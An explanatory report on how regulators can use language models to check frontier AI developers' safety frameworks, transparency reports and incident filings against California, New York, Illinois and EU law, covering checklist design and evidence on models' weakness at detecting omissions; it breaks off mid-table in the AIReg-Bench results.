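# Using language models to review frontier AI developers' safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reports

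## The documents developers must publish or file, and who reads them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For some years the larger ones have voluntarily, but unevenly, published documents about the dangers of their products: a policy on how the company tests for severe risks, and a long technical description with each new model. The California Legislature cited that unevenness in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, as a reason to make the reporting mandatory. The European Union had already legislated through its AI Act, and New York and Illinois have since followed California.

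Regulators can now regularly receive or download long documents about AI safety. Language models are good at searching long documents and answering questions about them. Whether a regulator should use language models for this depends on what the documents are, how many arrive, and who would otherwise read them.

### From framework to incident report

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It typically names capability thresholds (a level of skill at helping someone build a biological weapon, for instance), the tests for them, and the safeguards the company will add if a model crosses one. When the company releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report, which the developer can include in the system card. In Europe, the Code of Practice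 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign it send a similar document, called a Model Report, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If something later goes badly wrong, the developer files an incident report.

Each of these documents depends on the earlier ones. SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report for a model to summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the developer took to follow the framework for that model. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Someone reading an incident report may therefore go back to the framework to see whether the developer did what it had planned, and to the system card to see whether the tests had shown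 any warning.

SB 53 gives this connection legal force by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same civil penalty as one that fails to publish a framework. For example, a framework might promise that outside experts will test any model above a certain threshold before release, while the system card for such a model mentions no outside testing. The system card alone would show only an omission, but a reader who also has the framework has grounds to ask whether the company broke the law.

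Because the company writes the framework that the state then holds it to, a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. SB 53 only partly counters this problem, by listing the subjects a framework must cover and prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it, except statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### The four legal regimes

The American columns below follow the enacted texts of SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column combines the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with the Code of Practice. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

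| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers: a model above 10^26 operations. "Large" ones also have revenue above $500 million a year | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
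| Safety framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models send it to the AI Office | Large developers publish it, review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | As California | As California, from 2028 |
| Document on each model | Technical documentation for the AI Office on request; public summary of training content; Model Report to the AI Office for systemic-risk models | Transparency report on the company's website, at or before release | As California | As California, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
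| Summaries of risk from internal use | No equivalent quarterly filing | Large developers, to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), every three months by default | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months by default | Large developers, to the state emergency management agency, every three months by default |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office, without undue delay | To Cal OES within 15 days | To the same office within 72 hours | To the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
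| Registration | Notice to the Commission of a systemic-risk model | None | Large developers, renewed every two years | Large developers, renewed yearly |
| Compliance audit | None | None | None | Large developers, yearly by an independent third party, from 2028 |
| What the public sees | Training-content summary; condensed framework and Model Report only where needed to deal with the risk | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, list of registered developers | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report, list of registered developers |
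| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As New York |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's threshold for its heavier duties is a tenth of the American one, so a developer can owe systemic-risk duties for a model in the EU and none in California. The three American laws are much more alike, which lets a reviewer use most of one state's checklist for the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers operate their models nationwide.

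The states' requirements are mostly but not entirely the same. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires one that describes how it "approaches" them. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for the internal-use summaries, while New York's office must agree to any departure from a three-month schedule. In Illinois, the framework clause starts in 2028, but the transparency-report clause has no date of its own, so on its face it applies a year earlier, when the framework it refers to is not yet required.

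In all three states, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must produce a transparency report and incident reports, but only large developers face a civil penalty for missing or misleading documents.

Summaries of these laws blur the distinction between large developers and all frontier developers, which is a good reason to build any automated check from the statute itself. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes internal whistleblower channels as a duty of all frontier developers, but SB 53 requires them only of large ones. A checklist based on that article would wrongly flag a small developer that had no such channel. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* presents the law as one for large developers, but the law's incident-reporting duty covers every frontier developer,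 so a checklist based on that summary would miss a small developer's failure to report.

### Who reads them

SB 53 instructs Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it does not assign any agency to read the frameworks and transparency reports they publish. The Attorney General can sue over a deficient framework or transparency report once someone notices the deficiency. Because these documents are public, that person may as easily be a journalist or researcher as a state employee.

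New York has gone further towards appointing people to read these documents. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which weakens the complaint that a state cannot afford expert staff.

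Illinois requires a yearly audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out as the main thing missing from California's and New York's laws. Unlike outside readers, the auditor may see unredacted versions of what the company published. The auditor must report any material departures from the law.

Several offices receive similar material, so sharing it is an obvious next step. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

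### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office can also request documents that a company has not volunteered. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and a law-firm article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August. That was a Saturday, so the exact day may be wrong.

The requests came in two sets. One concerned safety and security, specifically how providers protect their models, what independent outside evaluations they commission, and how they monitor models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published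 a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked them for that summary and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

Sources differ on what the figure of 30 covers. A wire report on cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, applies it to all the requests, on both copyright and security. Mondaq's more specific account applies it only to the copyright requests. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is not public.

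These requests are binding. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, each must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted and set a deadline. A company that ignores a request or answers misleadingly risks the maximum fine in the table. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Neither account reports that the Office has done so, or that the requests have led to a fine or a finding of breach. Mondaq expects more requests.

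The companies in the copyright set lacked a required document. Finding that out takes a list of providers and a web browser, not elaborate software. Language models become relevant once a document exists and its contents are in doubt.

### How a language model reads a long document

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. By default it keeps no record of a document between uses. To answer a question about a system card, software puts the card's text and the question into a single input, and the model generates a response based on both.

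That input has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and English text averages about four tokens for every three words. A 200-page card with 500 words on a page has 100,000 words, or roughly 133,000 tokens. Several current models accept around a million tokens, so the card fits, but the input may exceed the limit if it also includes the framework, its older versions and the cards for the company's previous five models.

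When documents are too long for a model's context window, the usual solution is retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for finding information that is in the documents but badly for establishing that something is missing, because a model that receives ten passages has no access to the other four hundred. A regulator looking for omissions should supply the whole document if it fits, and otherwise go through it piece by piece.

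Asking a language model "Is this system card compliant?" invites a fluent essay, but a narrower question gives a result that someone can check. For example, a reviewer can ask if the document states whether an outside organisation assessed the model for catastrophic risk before release. The language model should answer yes, partly or no, copy out the sentence that supports its answer, and give the page. An ordinary program can then search the document for the copied sentence. If the sentence is not there, the language model made it up, an error known as hallucination.

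Checking that a quotation appears in the document catches invented quotations and little else. A model card might contain the sentence "we work closely with external experts", and a language model might offer it as proof of outside assessment. The quotation would pass the check even though the answer is wrong. A "no" is harder to check because there is no sentence to look up, and "no" is the answer that would prompt a regulator to act.

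Some other weaknesses are technical. Extracting text from a PDF often loses charts, and system cards present many results in charts. A model may also answer from an older version of a framework in its training data instead of from the text provided. Asking the same question twice can also produce different answers.

### How much there is to read, and whether to automate it

One argument against automation is that a single person could read a year's documents from six large developers in a little over six working weeks. This is a rough estimate based on assumed page counts, since system cards vary widely in length. It assumes that each developer releases five models a year with a 150-page card each, revises a 30-page framework once, so that there are two versions to read, and sends four ten-page internal-use summaries. That makes 850 pages per developer and 5,100 in all, which would take 255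 hours at 20 pages an hour. If the cards average 300 pages, the total rises to 9,600 pages and twelve weeks.

People can read these documents without a language model. Someone who reads every page also learns how a company usually writes, and so notices when its writing changes. Readers don't learn this from a model's list of findings, and the list may make things worse if they take "no problems found" as a reason not to open the document.

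The estimate covers reading each document once, but checking compliance with the law mostly requires comparing documents. A reviewer has to check a card for the required contents, then compare it with the framework in force on the release date, the previous card, and whatever outsiders have found. Four passes take 1,020 hours in the shorter case, or half a working year, and 1,920 hours in the longer one, close to a full year. A small team could still do this, but the work is repetitive and bunches around releases, and reviewers' attention flags on the fourth pass. A model can apply the same forty questions to every card on the day it appears, and recheck the old cards when someone adds a question.

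Timing is another reason to automate. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework on its own website but not to notify the state, so someone has to keep checking the site, which software does well. In New York, where incident reports arrive within 72 hours, a quick search of the company's earlier documents would help whoever is on duty.

Given these numbers, it makes sense for people to read every framework and card at least once, and for models to handle the comparisons, monitoring and repeated questions. Two things could upset this division. First, some of the strongest language models come from the companies whose filings are under review, so the choice of tool is delicate, especially for the confidential summaries. Second, the volume of documents could grow, because California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public report suspected incidents, and the number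 of those reports, unlike the number of system cards, has no natural limit.

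## Turning legal duties into a checklist

Before a language model can check every system card against a law, someone has to write the questions. Each question covers one element, meaning a single thing the law requires a document to contain, and is phrased so that a reviewer can answer yes, partly or no. One example is "Does the framework say how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report?"

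Writing the checklist mostly means splitting legal sentences into parts. Some of these splits are legal decisions, so a lawyer should make them or at least check them.

### Whether the duty applies

Before checking a document for the elements it should contain, a reviewer has to establish that the law required this developer to provide it for this model on this date. Skipping this step produces false alarms.

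California's test starts with computing power. The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company can cross it by continuing to train an old model. The $500 million revenue test comes next. It is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a developer can become "large" on 1 January without doing anything new.

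A transparency report is due when the developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. A new version of an existing model requires a report only if it is "substantially modified". SB 53 does not define that phrase but requires each large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides, so a reviewer may have to read the framework to learn whether a report was due.

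The EU test has more steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 line as carrying systemic risk. Free and open-source models may be exempt from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. Because the Code of Practice is voluntary, the Commission expects companies that have not signed it to report how they intend to comply. Running the Code's checklist on a non-signatory's documents would produce many "no" answers that don't show whether the company is meeting its legal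 duties.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue released a model in June 2025 after 3 × 10^25 operations of training. In October 2026, a missing document for that model is not yet a breach anywhere. The model is below California's compute threshold, and although the EU presumes it poses systemic risk, the company has until August 2027 to comply. If the company then puts another 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning into the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. The company now needs a published framework in California, and a transparency report by the time it releases the new version.

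The test is weakest on training compute, which developers often don't disclose. The Legislature seems to have expected this, since it told California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify them. Until outsiders can verify the figure, a checklist needs "unknown" as a possible answer, and a reviewer who proceeds without it should record the assumption. Apart from "substantially modified", the test consists of numbers, dates and a few yes-or-no facts, so ordinary software can apply it, and a language model helps only with finding the facts.

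### The elements in SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, most of which have more than one element. The last column of the table below gives the nearest requirement in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

| SB 53 subject | Elements | Nearest requirement in the EU Code |
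|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | National standards; international standards; industry best practices | Framework must be state of the art; Model Report relates security measures to standards |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | How the developer defines them; how it assesses them | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached |
| 3. Mitigations | How assessment results lead to safeguards | Safeguards needed at each tier |
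| 4. Review before a decision | Before deployment; before extensive internal use | Reasons for proceeding, in the Model Report |
| 5. Third parties | To assess risks; to assess whether safeguards work | Outside evaluators' reports, or a justification for having none |
| 6. Updates | How the developer revisits the framework; any criteria that trigger an update; how it identifies a substantial modification | Update process; changelog with version number and date |
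| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Against outsiders; against insiders | A goal naming the attackers to defend against, and the measures that meet it |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How the developer identifies them; how it responds | Processes for tracking and reporting serious incidents |
| 9. Internal governance | Practices that ensure staff carry out the framework | Who is responsible for systemic risk |
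| 10. Internal use of models | Risk from internal use; risk of a model getting round oversight | Description of how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who copies them has the model.)

This split gives twenty elements, though another lawyer might count fifteen or thirty. Subject 4 concerns the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and a developer could argue that describing one of the two is enough. The table uses the stricter reading, which requires both. This does little harm if the regulator's next step is to ask the company a question.

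A word as small as "any" can change what a "no" on the checklist means. Under subject 6, the framework must include "any criteria that trigger updates", so a developer with no such criteria has nothing to describe. A "no" there is worth recording, but it isn't a breach.

Each checklist question should follow the main verb of the legal duty. Subject 5 requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risk, so a framework that plainly states that the company uses no outside assessors has arguably satisfied it. A framework that praises outside assessment in general terms but never gives the company's own practice has not. The question should therefore be "Does the framework state whether and how the developer uses third parties to assess risk?" rather than "Does the developer use third parties?", which would turn a disclosure law into a rule about conduct. Reviewers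 should record the practice itself in a separate field.

The transparency report adds eleven elements. Seven apply to every frontier developer:

- its website
- a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

Large developers must also include the four summaries described earlier, which cover risk assessments, their results, the use of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can simply say so, but it can't leave the subject out.

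With the procedural duties, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing changes, the list has nearly forty questions. It also needs a separate answer for redactions. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. For a redacted passage, the question becomes whether the developer gave that description and reason.

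### The longer European lists

The EU has three documents to check, and the first covers general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form with eight groups of items: distribution and licences, general information, the model's properties, its uses, the training process, the training data, computing resources and energy consumption. Signatories may use another layout as long as they document the same information.

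Much of the form can be checked without a language model because it consists of tick boxes, dates, and figures with a stated precision. For example, the AI Office can see the amount of training computation to at least two significant figures, while national authorities get only its order of magnitude and companies building on the model don't get it. The AI Office has to request the items meant for it, and may request only those strictly necessary for its task at the time. Such an item is therefore missing only if the AI Office requested it and the reply left it out.

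The second document is the Safety and Security Framework, for signatories whose models carry systemic risk. Besides the counterparts in the table, it must contain several things that California does not require. The company must state at what points it will run lighter tests between full risk assessments. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and give its assumptions. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and by what process.

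The third document, the Model Report, is the most demanding. It must contain:

- a description of the model, its versions and its uses, together with a specification of how the company intends it to behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model)
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
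- the risk analysis, all relevant test results and how the company obtained them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the safeguards and their limitations, and plans for developing the model over the next six months
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient design

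Some of these elements are easy to check, such as whether five samples are included. Whether a justification is "detailed" is a judgment that should go to a person. Outsiders also see only the condensed public version, and an element missing from it may be present in the version the AI Office holds.

*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, already splits one of these duties, the model specification, into separate items in a rubric. Where the Code requires the company to provide "the system prompt", the rubric calls for the prompts of all the company's systems that use the model, such as the website, the mobile apps and the programming interface. That may well be what the drafters meant, but it is an interpretation, and a checklist should label it as one so that nobody mistakes it for the text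 of the Code.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53 and existing company policies, which makes it a good trial document for a new checklist. If the checklist returns "no" on an element that the example was supposed to cover, either the question or the example is faulty.

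### Three levels of question

A document can contain an element and still be nearly useless. For example, a reviewer can ask about the thresholds for catastrophic risk (subject 2) at three levels, and the two laws differ in the highest level they cover.

| Question about the thresholds | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned: does the framework set out thresholds and how the developer assesses them? | Required | Required |
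| Specific: could two people with the same test results agree on whether a model had crossed one? | Not expressly required | Required, since tiers must be "measurable" |
| Adequate: would the developer act before a model could contribute to a catastrophe? | Not required | The company must justify its tiers; the AI Office can judge the justification |

Real thresholds show the difference between the first two levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a threshold from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, that a model reaches when its capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". That is a threshold, so the first answer is yes. But almost any model that writes good code could facilitate a threat of some kind, and the sentence specifies nothing a tester could measure. G42's list of thresholds describes the biological one just as loosely, but another passage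 in the framework is more precise, referring to helping someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. A reviewer who sees only the list would mark the framework down unfairly.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more specific. It covers "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This specifies who gets the help, what they could do with it, and the baseline for comparison, but not what test result would count as meaningful, so the second-level answer is "partly". Breaking the second level into smaller questions (who, what, compared with what, on what evidence) makes the answer easier to check than a general impression of vagueness.

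It is unclear whether California requires measurable thresholds. SB 53 doesn't contain the word "measurable", and a California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with wording as loose as "could facilitate" fails to describe *how* the developer defines its thresholds. That argument looks reasonable against the vaguest frameworks but weak against one like OpenAI's. New York's regulator would have a firmer basis for it, because New York requires developers to describe each subject "in detail". The question isn't settled in Europe either, since the Code accepts qualitative scores such as "moderate" in risk estimates, and a signatory could argue that a tier defined in words is also measurable.

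Judging whether a framework's risk thresholds are adequate takes subject expertise. OpenAI's "High" level covers novices creating known threats, and its "Critical" level covers experts creating novel ones, or a model that completes the work without human intervention. A model that helps an expert create a known threat meets neither definition. Microsoft's framework rates this as medium risk, and OpenAI itself once rated two of its models as medium risk partly on that basis. Leaving it out may still be defensible, since the expert may hardly need the help. Someone who knows how weapons programmes fail has to decide which approach is right, and a regulator should use a language model's opinion at most to prompt that person's review.

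This judgement also involves the legal definition of a catastrophe. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of model behaviour: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or user. A company that set its thresholds for far larger disasters may have set them too high for California law.

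A reviewer can also check whether the framework has a threshold for each of the three kinds of behaviour, a question that falls between the first two levels. METR listed the threats that each company's policy covered in December 2025. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control. California's courts may eventually have to decide whether SB 53 requires a threshold for every kind of catastrophic risk or only a description of the thresholds a developer uses. For now, the checklist can record a missing threshold without calling it a violation.

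### How people have graded frameworks

Researchers were grading frameworks before any law required them, and their methods correspond roughly to the three levels.

METR's *Common Elements* checks whether the policies of twelve companies contain each of nine elements, and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve have safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine have capability thresholds (all but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA), and eight give conditions for halting development. METR does not score the policies, and its tally does not measure how good any of these passages are.

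The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions, which are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%.

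These low scores differ from METR's tally because the two reviews asked different questions. METR found accountability measures in every policy. Stelling and colleagues looked for particular ones. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and they found no internal audit role at seven of the twelve companies. They also noted that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps such as pausing development. Yet they list as a limitation that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. Much of what looks like a judgement of quality is many narrower questions about whether specific things are present, which is encouraging for anyone who wants software to help.

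A score of 18% is weak evidence about whether a framework complies with the law. The 65 criteria compare frameworks with the practices of mature high-risk industries, and California's SB 53 doesn't require all of those practices, such as having an executive risk officer. A framework could fail most of the criteria and still address all ten subjects listed in the law.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) focuses mainly on adequacy. Its seven criteria and 21 indicators are in three groups, which cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can be confident of both. Under "credibility", for instance, graders consider whether there is a clear causal path from the framework's measures to acceptable risk, whether empirical evidence supports that path, and whether experts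 agree. Graders mark each criterion from A to F based on how well the framework satisfies it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their grading criteria. Many are hard to measure objectively, which may make scores inconsistent. Grading takes judgement, which limits how many people could do it credibly, and graders may struggle to tell six tiers apart. The criteria are probably incomplete, they have equal weight though they are unlikely to be equally important, and they don't tell a company what to write instead. The paper suggests grading through surveys, audits with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades.

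The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. The edition of its AI Safety Index that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators across six domains. Many of the indicators concern what companies do outside their frameworks, so the overall grade is a poor reference point for checking one document.

We don't know how often two graders would reach the same answer. Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric without applying it, so there are no grades to compare. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, and they report their headline results without a rate of agreement between graders. A regulator would have to measure agreement itself, by having two people separately answer every element for the same few frameworks. If the two people agree on 95% of first-level answers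 but only 70% of second-level ones, a language model that differs from one of them on a quarter of the second-level answers may be no worse than a second human grader.

Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of their 780 combinations of company and criterion. A reviewer can compare a language model's answers with these human ones, as long as the model grades the same versions of the frameworks. The model may have seen the published answers in training, so a good result would need confirming on documents that nobody has graded in public.

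## Checking documents for missing or empty elements with a language model

A reviewer with a checklist can put each question to a language model. The hard part is getting answers that would stand up if the company disputed them. The six-step procedure below assumes the reviewer has already established that the law required the document.

### The procedure

The reviewer first saves a copy of the document, because companies can change a web page without notice. The reviewer also records the date, the address and a hash, which is a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anything in the file changes. If the company later disputes a finding, both sides can use the hash to confirm that they have the same text. The reviewer then compares some of the extracted text with the original pages, because a table lost in extraction would look like an omission.

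Next, software splits the text into numbered passages and keeps the heading and page number with each one. Ten pages is a workable length, so a 150-page system card becomes 15 passages of about 5,000 words each. Neighbouring passages should overlap by a paragraph so that sentences at a boundary keep their context. For the first reading, the model can still take the whole card at once if it fits in its context window. The passages are for the second search and for showing a person where to look.

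The third step is to ask the model about each element in a separate request that includes the legal text. For outside evaluators, the request might be: "Does this document summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in the risk assessment? Answer yes, partly or no. If yes or partly, copy the sentence that shows it. If partly, name what is missing."

Two recent studies favour separate questions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on clinical notes. In one example, a single overall check passed all three versions of a note, but checking each fact in turn found one missing, and a physician agreed. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a test about the EU AI Act in which one model marks another's answers. In early trials, the marking model came closer to the human author's judgement when it used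 short, explicit criteria than when it compared each answer with a reference answer.

Fourth, an ordinary program checks that the quotation supporting each "yes" appears in the frozen text. This catches only invented quotations, so in a separate request the model is given just the question and the quotation and has to judge whether the quotation answers the question. The earlier example, "we work closely with external experts", should fail because it is an empty element, meaning the document raises the subject but doesn't give the information the law requires.

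Fifth, a "no" from the first reading triggers a second search of the whole document. The model answers the same question about each of the 15 passages separately. Ordinary software also searches for other words the company might have used, such as "independent", "external", "red team" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or the names of known testing organisations. The reviewer then follows any links, since a framework may leave the detail to an appendix. If this finds nothing, the reviewer records a provisional "no" and passes it to a person with a list of what the search covered.

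The last step is to record the answer, and "yes, partly or no" is too short a list for the record.

| Answer on file | When to use it | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A passage answers the question | Quotation and page |
| Partly | A passage answers some of it | Quotation, page and the missing part |
| No | Both searches found nothing | Search terms and passages covered |
| Redacted, with reasons | The company removed text and described what and why | The company's description |
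| Redacted, without reasons | The company removed text and gave no account of it | Page image showing the gap |
| In another document | The text sends the reader elsewhere | A frozen copy of that document |
| Not due | The law did not require this element here | The fact that settles it |
| Unknown | A deciding fact is not public | The missing fact, and how it would change the answer |

Marking a redacted element as "no" would mean accusing a company of leaving out something it may have written and lawfully withheld. The mistake is easy to make because a blacked-out paragraph can leave no trace in the extracted text, so a reviewer should look at the page images before accepting a "no".

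### Why a "no" is harder to establish than a "yes"

One sentence can be enough to show that a document contains an element, but showing that the element is missing requires checking every sentence. People face this difficulty too, but language models seem to have an additional one.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its reported lines that are missing. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Scores were 56.9% lower on average for missing lines than for inserted ones.

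Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each part of a text to the others. Attention works on text that is present, so it has nothing to match where text is missing. In support, they found that putting a marker wherever they had removed a line raised scores by 35.7% on average. A checklist question may help in a similar way, because it gives the model a description of the missing item to look for, though nobody has tested this on safety frameworks. Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that holds for system cards, a single omission in a nearly complete card is harder to detect than omissions in a card with many gaps.

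The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones are much stronger. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives some reason to think the weakness persists in newer models. It had models review complete and incomplete lists of acceptable answers. When two items were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, yet they added about 1.1 unnecessary items to each complete list. More capable models added items more readily but were no better at finding the missing ones. This is a good reason never to ask a model "What is missing from this framework?", since it would probably reply with plausible complaints whether or not anything was missing.

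People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This supports having human reviewers give more attention to the model's "no" answers than to its "yes" answers.

### AIReg-Bench: how closely models match lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of language models as compliance reviewers. It measures whether a model reading a company's technical documentation judges compliance with the EU AI Act as lawyers do. Because real documentation of this kind is rarely public, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems, steering a third towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations. The excerpts cover eight uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch,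 and five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

Six people with legal training, some of them still students, reviewed the excerpts, with three assigned to each. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and explained each score. Ten models then did the same with the same materials, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

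They measured agreement with two statistics that correct for luck. Suppose two reviewers each answer "yes" to 90 of 100 checklist questions and agree on 90 of them. That sounds impressive, but two people who said "yes" 90% of the time at random would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

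Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. AIReg-Bench uses a weighted version for its five-point scale, in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but can handle more than two reviewers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

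| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median expert | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
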